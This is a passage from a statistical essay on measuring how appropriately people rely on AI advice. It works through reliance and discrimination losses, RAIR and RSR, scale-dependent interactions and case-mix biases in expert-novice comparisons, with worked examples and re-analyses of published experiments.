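- The mis-reliant benchmark, $R^m$, is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did but chooses the right occasions.

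With $B$ for the participants' actual score, the two losses are

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Both are measured by how much they lower the score, so even a large deviation from the ideal reliance level can produce little loss. For example, if the person and the AI were both guessing, every reliance level would do equally well.

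### The worked example, without and with a clue

Suppose nothing in a case indicates whether the AI is right. When a novice and the AI disagree, the AI is right 32 times out of 44, so a rational novice always follows it and scores 80. When an expert and the AI disagree, the AI is right only 8 times out of 26, so a rational expert never follows it and scores 90. These are the highest scores possible without such an indication. But the novice accepts every piece of wrong advice and has an RSR of 0, while the expert rejects every piece of correct advice and has a RAIR of 0. Those ratios would suggest complete over-reliance among novices and complete under-reliance among experts.

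Without a clue to whether advice is right, $\Delta$ is zero and the formulas for the two losses are undefined. The people in the worked example must have some clue, because they follow right advice more often than wrong advice.

Now suppose that three quarters of the AI's wrong answers contain a visible flaw and none of its right answers do. Novices have 12 disagreements in which the AI is wrong, and the flaw shows in 9. A rational novice rejects the AI's answer in those 9 and follows it in the other 35, where the AI is right 32 times. With the 48 questions that both got right, the novice scores 48 + 9 + 32 = 89. For experts, the flaw shows in 13.5 of their 18 disagreements with a wrong AI. The AI is right in 8 of the 12.5 disagreements without a visible flaw, so a rational expert should now follow it there and scores 72 + 13.5 + 8 = 93.5.

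| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 80 | 90 |
| Rational benchmark | 89 | 93.5 |
| Value of rational complementation | 9 | 3.5 |
| Rational reliance level | 80% | 48% |
| Actual reliance level | 43% | 33% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 75.7 | 92.4 |
| Actual score | 73 | 89.5 |
| Reliance loss, in points | 13.3 | 1.1 |
| Discrimination loss, in points | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Novices lose most of their points by following the AI too rarely, while experts lose most of theirs by following it in the wrong cases. Training novices to find flaws would recover at most 2.7 points unless they also followed the AI more often.

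The discrimination loss comes from accepting answers with visible flaws. People can't tell right answers from wrong ones when neither shows a flaw, so if they follow half of the right answers, they should also follow half of the wrong ones without a visible flaw. For novices, that accounts for 1.5 of the 3 wrong answers they accepted. The other 1.5 had a visible flaw. Replacing those with answers that had no visible flaw would have raised the score by 2.7 points without changing how often novices followed the AI.

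Both groups have the same $d'$ and $c$, but their losses differ because the groups disagree with the AI on different mixes of cases. Dividing the losses by the possible gain $\Delta$, as Guo and colleagues do, changes the comparison again. The discrimination losses are nearly equal in points, but as a share of the possible gain they are 0.30 for novices and 0.82 for experts. A paper that compares experts with novices on these shares should also report the losses in points.

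The clue also changes whether experts' reliance counts as too high or too low. Without it, their rational reliance level is zero, so following the AI in 33% of disagreements is over-reliance. With it, the rational level is 48%, so the same behaviour is under-reliance. A researcher therefore has to establish what people could have known before judging whether they relied too much.

Letting people choose only between two recommendations also lowers the benchmark. If a novice and the AI give the same wrong answer to a yes/no question and the flaw is visible, a rational person would pick the other answer, and both groups could then reach 95.

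### Re-analyses of three experiments

To calculate the benchmark from real data, researchers have to estimate what an ideal decision-maker would know about each case. When every case is a different text, they can't group identical cases to learn how often the AI is right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they treat the experiment's data as the whole truth, which in practice lets the ideal decision-maker know the right answer to each case. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and learn the best choice for each group. Their main results use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound led to the same conclusions.

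The upper bound can make discrimination look worse than it is. In the worked example, it would give benchmarks of 92 and 98, the scores for always choosing the better of the two answers. The discrimination loss would then rise from 2.7 to 6 points for novices and from 2.9 to 8 for experts, mostly because the bound assumes an ideal decision-maker who recognises even errors with no visible flaw.

Guo and colleagues first re-analysed an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people working alone were right 51%. Lai and Tan had concluded that people performed better and trusted the AI more as they received more information from it. The re-analysis found that always copying the AI would have beaten the participants in every condition, and that the benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's own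 accuracy. The design therefore left people almost no room to improve on the AI, whatever explanation they received.

Participants who saw a heatmap of influential words had about the same reliance loss as participants who were told the AI's accuracy, but a larger discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people see where the AI would outperform them. The figure was the same for every review, so it seems unlikely to have done this alone. People may have combined it with their own confidence, which varies from review to review.

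Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made the AI about as accurate as the participants. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the part of that study that used multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had found complementarity in every condition but no significant benefit from explanations. With explanations, participants were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance.

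The re-analysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the gap between their score and the benchmark was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either this loss or the loss from excess reliance. Participants also achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the better partner. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations for this task should help people see where the AI is likely to fail, since adjusting their overall trust would improve scores little. Excess reliance may have had such a small effect partly because the questions had four options. When the person and the AI give different wrong answers, the score is the same whichever one the person picks.

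Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked lay people to predict from a defendant's profile whether the person would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's prediction with the profile, and others made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found a lower reliance loss among people who answered first, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This suggests that having people answer first can change how much they follow the AI, even if it doesn't help them choose when to follow it. Participants also did better relative to the baseline when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no.

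Discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge the AI's chance of being right or because they misjudge their own, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't separate these causes. They also expect most attempts to reduce one of the two losses would affect the other.

### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

The rational novice with an RSR of zero illustrates a wider disagreement about what "appropriate" should mean. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two standards. Under outcome-graded reliance, people behave appropriately if they accept advice that turns out to be right and reject advice that turns out to be wrong. Under strategy-graded reliance, they do so if they follow whichever partner they could expect to do better. RSR and the over-reliance rate use the first standard, while Guo and colleagues' framework uses the second.

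Fok and Weld favour judging reliance by strategy rather than outcome. They object that outcomes are known only afterwards, so by an outcome-based measure, a patient who chose the best doctor would have chosen inappropriately if the treatment failed. They also describe two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the measure counts following the advice as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. In another example, a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. Someone unsure should clearly follow the AI, but an outcome-based measure would count the rare failure as a human error.

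Fok and Weld's last example involves Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. They then get help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see when it is right. Both accept its right answers and otherwise decide for themselves, so their reliance is close to perfect when judged by outcome. Yet with the AI's help, Avery still scores only 82% and Blake 55%. Fok and Weld regard this as a weakness of the outcome standard. It could equally be a strength when comparing experts with novices, because Avery and Blake differ only in what they know, and a measure of how they use advice should give them the same score.

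The outcome standard has other advantages. Over many cases, much of the luck averages out. A loan officer who follows the AI on identical applications will accept right and wrong advice at the same rate, and a researcher who compares the two rates will correctly conclude that the officer did not tell right advice from wrong. The objection about identical loans therefore applies mainly to judging single decisions, or to reading RSR without RAIR. Outcomes also matter to an organisation that employs people to catch the AI's errors. The rational novice catches none, and RSR shows this, whereas a strategy-based measure would give the novice a perfect score. If missed errors are especially harmful, the decision-theoretic framework can give them more weight, but someone has to specify that weight.

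The hardest part of applying the strategy standard is deciding what people should base their expectations on. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. People who consider only past accuracy will always follow the same partner, which can't produce complementarity. They can also consider features of the case, as photographers do when they override automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. Someone who knows that the AI rarely gives false positives might check only its negative answers. People might also use the explanation, though Fok and Weld think it seldom adds to what the other information provides. Each basis can imply a different ideal level of reliance, as the visible flaw did for experts.

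### What an explanation can add

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check it quickly. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the model, but don't show whether the review is genuine. Fok and Weld classified 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification. All five results where it did showed complementarity, as did three of the other 24, but in those three studies people may have done as well with the AI's answer and confidence alone. Fok and Weld classified the results themselves after the outcomes were known, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

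*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes the claim that explanations have to be verifiable. An explanation that doesn't reveal the right answer can still be useful if people can learn how it correlates with the truth. A visible flaw is one such clue. When novices disagree with the AI, seeing no flaw raises the chance that the AI is right from 73% to 91%.

Guo and colleagues instead assume, in a footnote to their definition of the benchmark, that an explanation is a partial or noisy version of information the ideal decision-maker already has from the case and the AI's answer. An explanation therefore can't raise the benchmark and can only help real people get closer to it, for example by showing them something they had overlooked.

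Suppose the flaw in the worked example is that the AI ignored a line in the patient's notes. The ideal reader notices this unaided, so the benchmark for novices is 89 with or without an explanation. A real novice may notice it only when the explanation shows which lines the AI used. If a researcher set the benchmark by what novices could see for themselves, it would be 80 without the explanation and 89 with it. Novices' failure to notice the flaw without an explanation would then count as missing information, whereas under the ideal-reader benchmark it would count as poor discrimination.

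The assumption is reasonable for highlighted words, which repeat part of the case. It fails if the explanation adds new information, such as a test result the person hasn't seen. The assumption also sets the same ideal reading of the case for experts and novices, although an expert might already see the flaw that an explanation would reveal to a novice.

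## How unequal unaided accuracy creates, reverses or hides an effect of expertise

Experts disagree with the AI less often than novices do, and are more often right when they disagree. So an explanation that changes both groups' behaviour in the same way will usually change their accuracy by different amounts.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) names three things that determine how well people perform with AI: their own capabilities, the information the AI supplies, and their ability to use that information. A difference in accuracy gain between experts and novices combines the effects of their own capabilities and their ability to use the AI's information.

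### The same behaviour with different weights

In the gain formula, $a \times \text{RAIR} - b \times (1 - \text{RSR})$, the weights $a$ and $b$ are the shares of cases in which only the AI or only the person is right at first. If an explanation changes the two rates, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = a \times \Delta\text{RAIR} + b \times \Delta\text{RSR}$$

In the worked example, $a$ is 0.32 for novices and 0.08 for experts, while $b$ is 0.12 for novices and 0.18 for experts. A 10-point rise in RAIR improves novices' accuracy four times as much as experts', because novices have four times as many wrong answers that the AI could correct. Experts gain 1.5 times as much as novices from the same rise in RSR, because they have more right answers that incorrect AI advice could overturn.

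With advice alone, novices score 73 and experts score 89.5. The next table shows the effects of adding four different explanations. $M$ is an explanation's effect on experts minus its effect on novices.

| What the explanation changes | Novices' accuracy | Experts' accuracy | $M$ | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR +10 points in both groups | +3.2 | +0.8 | −2.4 | helps novices more |
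| RSR +10 points in both groups | +1.2 | +1.8 | +0.6 | helps experts more |
| RAIR +10 and RSR −10 in both groups | +2.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | helps novices, harms experts |
| RAIR +10 in novices, +40 in experts | +3.2 | +3.2 | 0 | no moderation |

In the top two rows, experts and novices respond identically, but the difference in their unaided accuracy creates an apparent effect of expertise. An explanation that helps people accept good advice seems to suit novices, and one that helps them reject bad advice seems to suit experts.

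Accuracy gain is the right measure for deciding whom to equip with a tool. If a clinic can afford the explanations for only half its staff, and everyone sees similar cases, giving them to the novices will prevent 3.2 errors per 100 cases, compared with 0.8 if it gives them to the experts. The reason for the difference doesn't affect that decision. A designer who wants to know whether experts understand the explanation needs the two behaviour rates instead.

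Accuracy gains are also less likely to hold when the AI changes. The explanation in the third row, for example, makes everyone more willing to switch. If it were paired with an AI that is right 95% of the time instead of 80%, and both groups changed their behaviour by the same amounts as before, novices would gain 3.5 points and experts would gain 0.5. The explanation would no longer reduce experts' accuracy, even though their response to it had not changed.

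### Reversed and hidden effects

The third row is the most misleading of the four. A research team with that result would probably recommend withholding the explanation from experts or designing a different one for them. That might be reasonable advice for this AI, but the team would be wrong to conclude that experts had misread the explanation or resisted it. Both groups became more willing to follow the AI, which raises novices' accuracy and lowers experts' accuracy.

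A larger experiment would make the mistake more likely. Suppose 20 people in each of the four cells (experts and novices, with and without the explanation) answer all 100 questions. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of $M$ is about 1.7 points, and the team would find a significant interaction about 42% of the time. With 100 people in each cell, they would find one about 98% of the time. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan call this kind of error replicable, because running the same study again gives the same wrong answer.

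The bottom row of the table shows the opposite problem. With the explanation, novices correct 19.2 of their 32 correctable errors instead of 16, and experts correct 7.2 of their 8 instead of 4. The correction rate therefore rises from 50% to 60% for novices and from 50% to 90% for experts. But each group gains 3.2 right answers, so expertise would appear to make no difference in a study of accuracy.

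Experts can also gain at most 4 points from further corrections, because they were already correcting 4 of their 8 correctable errors. Novices gain that much when their RAIR rises by only 12.5 points. If an explanation raises novices' RAIR by more than that, experts cannot match the gain through corrections, however well they use the explanation.

This is a ceiling effect, and it sets in below 100% accuracy. Novices can reach at most 92% and experts 98%, so a perfect explanation could add 19 points to novices' scores with advice alone and 8.5 points to experts'.

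### Why the least accurate people usually gain most

The same argument applies to a whole range of abilities. Write $h$ for a person's unaided accuracy and $p$ for the AI's. If errors are independent and everyone has the same RAIR and RSR, the gain from advice is

$$\text{gain} = p \times \text{RAIR} - h \times \left[\,p \times \text{RAIR} + (1 - p)(1 - \text{RSR})\,\right]$$

Nothing inside the square brackets can be negative, so people with higher unaided accuracy gain less unless nobody switches. With the worked example's rates, the gain is $0.40 - 0.45h$. It falls by 4.5 points for each extra 10 points of unaided accuracy and reaches zero when unaided accuracy is about 89%.

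Larger gains among less skilled people are therefore what we would expect even if everyone used the AI in the same way. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Their average accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate without AI gained 0.34 points less from it (p = 0.052).

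Martin separates a person's room to improve from their judgement about when to rely on AI by adding a measure of calibration, which is how close a radiologist's average confidence is to their accuracy. Among radiologists with similar calibration, the disadvantage of the more accurate ones grew to 0.69 points (p = 0.005). Among those with similar accuracy, the better calibrated gained 0.49 points more per standard deviation (p = 0.026).

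The calibration result is better evidence about how people use advice. It compares radiologists with about the same number of errors to correct, so differences in unaided accuracy can't easily explain it. But it is not very robust, because the association was no longer significant with two other measures of how well confidence matched accuracy (p = 0.12 and 0.24).

### Percentage points, errors and odds

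So far, every effect has been in percentage points, but measuring the proportion of errors removed can change which group appears to benefit more. Suppose another explanation raises novices' accuracy from 60% to 70% and experts' from 90% to 95%. Novices gain more percentage points (10 versus 5), but experts' error rate falls by a larger proportion (half versus a quarter).

| Scale | Novices, 60% to 70% | Experts, 90% to 95% | Larger effect |
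|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +10 | +5 | novices |
| Relative increase in right answers | 17% | 6% | novices |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 50% | experts |
| Change in log-odds | +0.44 | +0.75 | experts |

The log-odds of being right are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is now the person's accuracy. When the experts' accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, their odds of being right more than double, from 9:1 to 19:1, while the novices' odds rise from 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1.

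All four calculations are correct, and neither noise nor sample size explains why they disagree. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this kind of disagreement with a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though both are increases of 10 km/h.

Statisticians have the same problem with medical treatments. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) notes that a treatment's effect can be constant across groups on one scale and vary on another. It also gives a reason to look for the scale on which the effect varies least, since an effect that is constant across the groups in a study is more likely to hold in other groups.

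An interaction can also depend on the measurement scale when the outcome has no ceiling. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 cases in which two variables have separate, additive effects on the logarithm of an outcome. Their interaction is not significant in a regression on the logarithm (p = 0.57), but it is significant in a regression on the outcome itself. The same can happen with decision times, which some reliance studies record. If an explanation adds 50% to everyone's time, it adds more seconds for the group that was slower without it.

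### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Psychologists have known about this for decades, mainly from Loftus's *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). He imagined a memory experiment that tests people after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions. Accuracy falls more under one condition, so the researcher concludes that people forget faster under that condition.

But accuracy is only an indirect measure of what the researcher cares about, the quality of the information in memory. Loftus drew four possible curves relating that quality to accuracy, all of them rising. For the same data, two of the curves imply that forgetting was faster in the condition where accuracy fell further, one implies that it was equally fast in both conditions, and one implies that it was slower. The researcher therefore cannot compare the rates of forgetting without knowing the curve.

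Loftus's rule is that if we know only that the curve rises, we can trust an interaction only when the lines on the graph cross or touch. They cross if the explanation helps one group and harms the other. When it helps both groups by different amounts, as in the 60-to-70 and 90-to-95 example, some rising curve will make the two effects equal. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions removable. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend the argument and conclude that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. In a comparison of experts with novices, the smallest effect will often be the interaction, because the groups differ so much to begin with.

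Knowing more about the curve allows firmer conclusions. Suppose accuracy rises more slowly as people's underlying use of the AI improves, which is plausible as scores approach 100%. Loftus shows that for a curve of this shape, if the higher-scoring group gained more points, it must also have improved more on the underlying scale. It must also have improved more if both groups gained the same number of points. If the higher-scoring group gained fewer points, the result is ambiguous. A study in which experts gain at least as many points as novices is therefore stronger evidence of moderation than one in which they gain fewer.

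In a common result that falls between these types, an explanation significantly helps novices but has no detectable effect on experts. Wagenmakers and colleagues call this "borderline nonremovable" because it remains under every change of scale only if the effect on experts is exactly zero. A non-significant test can't establish that the effect is zero, especially near the ceiling, where small differences are hard to detect.

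Researchers often overlook that an interaction may be removable. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified the 66 significant two-by-two interactions that the journal *Psychology and Aging* published in 2008. Of these, 4 crossed, 20 were removable and 42 were borderline. In a questionnaire that included a removable interaction, 4 of 100 psychology students and academics recognised it as one.

A reviewer objected that it is still useful to know, for example, that older people forget more over a week. Wagenmakers and colleagues agreed. They accept an interaction as a statement about the observed scores, and object only when researchers assume that it also holds for the underlying process. The clinic deciding whom to equip can likewise use the percentage points as they stand.

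### Where the crossing rule fails

Unequal unaided accuracy can produce a crossover interaction even when experts and novices respond to an explanation in the same way. The explanation that makes everyone more willing to switch changes both groups' behaviour by exactly the same amount, but it raises novices' accuracy from 73% to 75% and lowers experts' from 89.5% to 88.5%. The interaction is interpretable by Loftus's rule because the effects have opposite signs, so no change of scale could make them equal.

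The rule assumes that accuracy rises with a single underlying quantity, along the same curve for everyone. It fails here because greater willingness to follow advice raises accuracy for people who are usually wrong when they disagree with the AI, but lowers it for people who are usually right when they disagree. Loftus mentions a similar exception in a note: in yes/no memory tests, accuracy doesn't rise steadily with a person's threshold for saying "yes", because the threshold can be too high or too low.

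Nor do the usual alternatives to percentage points restore equality. The next table converts three of the earlier cases.

| Change in behaviour | Log-odds: novices | Log-odds: experts | Errors: novices | Errors: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR +10 in both | +0.17 | +0.09 | −12% | −8% |
| RAIR +10, RSR −10 in both | +0.10 | −0.10 | −7% | +10% |
| RAIR +10 in novices, +40 in experts | +0.17 | +0.40 | −12% | −30% |

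In log-odds, the experts' response in the bottom row is larger than the novices', a difference that was not visible in percentage points. But in the top row, novices still appear to have responded about twice as strongly as experts, when the responses were identical. Changing the scale can adjust for experts being nearer to 100%, but not for the particular mix of disagreements each group has with the AI, because that also depends on the AI's accuracy and on which errors it shares with people. To adjust for that mix, the researcher needs RAIR and RSR themselves.

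But RAIR and RSR also have ceilings. Suppose an explanation adds 0.5 to the log-odds of accepting good advice in both groups. RAIR then rises by 12 percentage points in a group that starts at 0.5, but by 4 in a group that starts at 0.9. The worked example avoids this problem because both groups start with the same rates, which may not be true in real studies.

### Interactions in logistic regressions

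Researchers often analyse right and wrong answers with logistic regression, which works in log-odds. To test moderation by expertise, they fit

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 g + \beta_{12}\,xg$$

where $P$ is the probability of a right answer, $x$ is 1 for people who see the explanation and 0 for others, and $g$ is 1 for experts and 0 for novices. They then check whether $\beta_{12}$, the interaction coefficient, differs from zero.

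With the 60-to-70 and 90-to-95 example, $\beta_{12}$ is +0.31, which suggests that the explanation helps experts more. In probabilities, the interaction is the difference between the two differences:

$$(0.95 - 0.90) - (0.70 - 0.60) = -0.05$$

The two measures have opposite signs. *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (Ai and Norton, 2003) drew economists' attention to this possibility and showed how to calculate the interaction in probabilities and its standard error. Norton, Wang and Ai report in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that 72 articles in 13 economics journals between 1980 and 2000 used interaction terms in such models, and that none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

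Even when the interaction coefficient is exactly zero, the effect on probabilities can differ between groups. If the explanation added 0.44 to the log-odds of both groups, novices would rise from 60% to 70% and experts from 90% to 93.3%, so novices would gain 6.7 points more. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used logistic regression to test whether AI assistance misled people who were rating answers. When the AI was wrong, showing them its evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence lowered the log-odds of a correct rating by 0.64. That would be a drop of about 16 points for people who start at 60%, but only about 7 points for people who start at 90%.

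Ai and Norton's conclusion that researchers should report the interaction in probabilities is disputed. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, distinguishes conceptual interactions, in which one variable really changes the influence of another, from mechanical ones, which arise only because probabilities are bounded. The coefficient captures the conceptual part, while the change in probability combines both. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls the mechanical part "compression".

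Simonsohn thinks the choice between the change in probability and the coefficient depends on the question. In his example, a school texts parents when their child misses homework. If the school wants to know how many more students will get an A, the ceiling is real because the best students would have got an A anyway, so the change in probability is the right measure. If it wants to know whether students become more involved in the class, he would use the coefficient, because grades are only a proxy for involvement.

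Rohrer and Arslan agree that the question should decide which measure to use, but they object to treating the coefficient as the default for basic research. Using it means assuming a hidden continuous quantity related to the outcome by one particular curve, and researchers rarely defend that assumption. They simulated a company that offers mentoring to reduce resignations. Mentoring cut the share of staff who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. It prevented more resignations on site (13.9 per 100 staff, compared with 3.4), but it removed a larger share of the risk among remote staff (76%, compared with 30%), and the coefficient also showed a larger effect among remote staff.

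To keep as many people as possible now, the company should mentor on-site staff. If it expects the high risk on site to pass, it might do better to mentor remote staff. An organisation choosing who gets AI explanations faces a similar choice if it expects its novices to improve or its cases to change.

If the outcome is accuracy, neither side of this dispute offers an adequate measure for the designer's question about behaviour. The coefficient removes the compression near 100% but not the difference in case mix, so part of what Simonsohn would call a conceptual interaction could still come from how many answers each group already knew. Two separate logistic regressions would come closer, one on only the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, and the other on only the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

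### Publishing the counts and matching the groups

Readers can separate behaviour from case mix only if a paper reports, for each group and condition, how many cases fell into each of four cells before advice (both right, only the AI right, only the person right, both wrong) and how many in each cell had a correct final answer. These eight counts are enough to calculate accuracy, the over- and under-reliance rates, RAIR and RSR. On a yes/no task, they also give the agreement and switching rates. A one-stage trial can only estimate the cell sizes, using a separate unaided group that answers the same questions.

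It also helps to report effects on more than one scale, as both Rohrer and Arslan and Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend. The scales seldom conflict when the groups are about equally accurate without AI. This was the case in Chen and colleagues' tutoring study, where the Prolific group's average gain with AI was about twice the tutors', whether measured in percentage points, log-odds or the share of errors removed. The choice of scale therefore doesn't explain the difference, but chance still could.

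Wagenmakers and colleagues also suggest matching, which means adjusting the task until both groups start with about the same score. In a memory experiment, the researcher might give some people more time to study. In a study of AI advice, the researcher could give experts harder questions. If the experts then scored 60 alone, the AI still scored 80, and their errors were independent, experts would have the same opportunities as novices: 32 wrong answers they could correct by following the AI and 12 right answers they could lose by following it.

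*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) includes two groups that happen to have nearly equal baseline accuracy. On trials where the AI was misleading, non-experts judging art were right 51.2% of the time at baseline, and professionals judging dermatology cases 51.0%. Misleading advice lowered accuracy by 17.2 points for the non-experts and 7.1 points for the professionals.

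When the advice is always wrong, the gain formula reduces to $-b \times (1 - \text{RSR})$, where $b$ is unaided accuracy. The groups' average RSRs were 0.67 and 0.85, so the formula gives losses of 17.1 and 7.6 points, close to the observed losses. Because the groups had nearly equal unaided accuracy, the difference in losses must come mainly from behaviour.

The professionals lost less because they rarely switched, which doesn't show that they were better at spotting bad advice. They followed advice that contradicted them 10% of the time when it was right and 15% when it was wrong, compared with 31% and 33% for the non-experts. The paper treats the comparison as descriptive because the two groups also did different tasks.

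### Comparing the data with identical behaviour

When matching isn't possible, researchers can calculate the difference in gains they would have found if both groups had behaved identically. They keep each group's own cell counts, apply one shared RAIR and RSR to both groups, and compare the resulting difference with the observed one.

Morrison and colleagues' bird study shows how much unequal unaided accuracy can explain. In the counts reconstructed earlier for participants who saw images, experts and novices together followed right advice in 188 of 255 qualifying cases and kept a right answer against wrong advice in 73 of 109. The next table compares the observed gains over unaided accuracy, in percentage points, with the gains expected if both groups had these rates.

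| Participants who saw images | Non-experts | Experts | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gain | 34.7 | 9.5 | 25.1 |
| Gain if both had a RAIR of 0.74 and an RSR of 0.67 | 31.7 | 11.3 | 20.4 |

About 80% of the gap would have occurred even if experts and non-experts had treated the advice in the same way. For participants who saw sentences instead of images, the share is about 90%. These figures cover the advice and the explanation together. To isolate the explanation, a researcher would repeat the calculation for people who saw advice alone and subtract the result.

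Chance could also account for some of the remaining difference. To check, a researcher can simulate the experiment several thousand times, drawing each final answer at random from the shared rates, and count how often the simulated gap is at least as large as the observed one. For the images, the remaining 5 points would be a little more than two standard errors if all answers were independent. But each participant gave 12 answers, so a proper simulation would also let some people be generally more willing to switch than others.

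The choice of shared rates also affects the result. Pooling the cases gives more weight to the group that supplied more of them, and in the bird study 102 of the 109 cases behind the shared RSR came from experts. The expected gap would be 18 points if both groups had the experts' rates. It would be 26 points, slightly more than the observed gap, if both had the non-experts' rates, but the non-experts' RSR comes from only seven answers. Differences in case mix therefore explain roughly three quarters to all of the gap, and a paper that uses this method should report the whole range.

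## Which cases and which people enter the comparison

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) adjust for how many answers each group knew, but not for which ones. A case counts towards RAIR only if the person first got it wrong. Experts miss mostly hard questions, while novices also miss easy ones, so the two groups' RAIR scores are based on different mixes of questions.

Suppose that 70 of the 100 questions in the worked example are easy and 30 are hard, and that the AI is right on 80% of each kind. Working alone, novices still score 60 and experts 90. RAIR now varies with difficulty instead of being fixed at 0.5. After a wrong first answer, both groups accept right advice on 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, perhaps because the AI's answers to hard questions are harder to check.

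| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: first wrong, AI right | 16 | 1 |
| Easy: corrected (80%) | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Hard: first wrong, AI right | 16 | 7 |
| Hard: corrected (40%) | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| RAIR | 19.2 of 32 = 0.60 | 3.6 of 8 = 0.45 |

Experts seem more reluctant than novices to accept correct advice, even though an expert and a novice who miss the same question respond to advice in the same way. If RSR is 0.75 for both groups, $d'$ is 0.93 for novices and 0.55 for experts, so experts would also seem worse at telling good advice from bad.

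The error can go the other way. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people without expertise relied on AI more as tasks became more complex. If both groups accepted right advice on 40% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones, novices would still have a RAIR of 0.60, but experts would have 0.75.

To remove the gap, a researcher can calculate RAIR separately for easy and hard questions, then average the two figures using the same weights for both groups. If easy and hard questions are weighted equally, both groups score 0.60. If they are weighted by the experts' mix of one easy question to seven hard ones, both score 0.45. Because the scores depend on the weights, a paper should report the weights it used.

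Selection distorts RSR less in this example. RSR uses cases where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. Hard cases make up 17% of the novices' qualifying cases and 24% of the experts'.

Giving experts harder questions until they also score 60 alone would make both groups' error counts equal, but it would not solve the problem, because the experts' errors would still be on harder questions.

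Stratifying by difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the participants' own answers. Casolin and colleagues rated their 12 bird photographs from 1 to 4 by how clearly they showed the bird. Each level therefore has an average of three photographs, and the AI was right on fewer than two of these on average. The pilot study that He and colleagues used to choose logic questions of similar difficulty had only six participants who passed the attention checks. Experts also make so few errors on easy questions that their RAIR on those questions may be based on only a few answers.

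### People with no ratio

In a short experiment, many experts make none of the initial errors needed to calculate RAIR. If experts are right 90% of the time unaided and receive correct advice on 8 trials, about 43% of them ($0.9^8 = 0.43$) will answer all 8 correctly at first, so their RAIR is undefined. Another 38% will make exactly one error, so their RAIR can only be 0 or 1. Among novices who are right 60% of the time, the figures are 2% and 9%.

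RSR has the same weakness when the AI makes few errors. He et al. gave participants wrong advice on two questions in each batch of six, so a person's RSR for a batch could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants who underestimated their score had an average RSR of 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The maximum possible with that average is 0.47, so roughly nine in ten of them must have scored 0 or 1.

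Researchers must decide how to handle participants who have no ratio. Suppose both groups have a true rate of 80% for accepting correct advice and see it on 8 trials.

| People with no qualifying case | Novices' average RAIR | Experts' average RAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Set to 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Set to 0 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

Casolin and colleagues set undefined ratios to 50%, which they regard as neither appropriate nor inappropriate. They say this problem arises when a participant's first answer matches the AI's on every trial. RAIR is undefined more often than that, because it has no value whenever a participant's first answers are right on every question the AI gets right. The AI was right on seven of the study's photographs, so a participant with 80% unaided accuracy would have no RAIR about 21% of the time. These 50% values would go mostly to the more accurate participants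 and pull their average towards 50%, whatever explanation they saw.

Excluding these people avoids the distortion in the table but discards 43% of the experts. If the most accurate experts also treat advice differently from the others, the remaining sample misrepresents the group.

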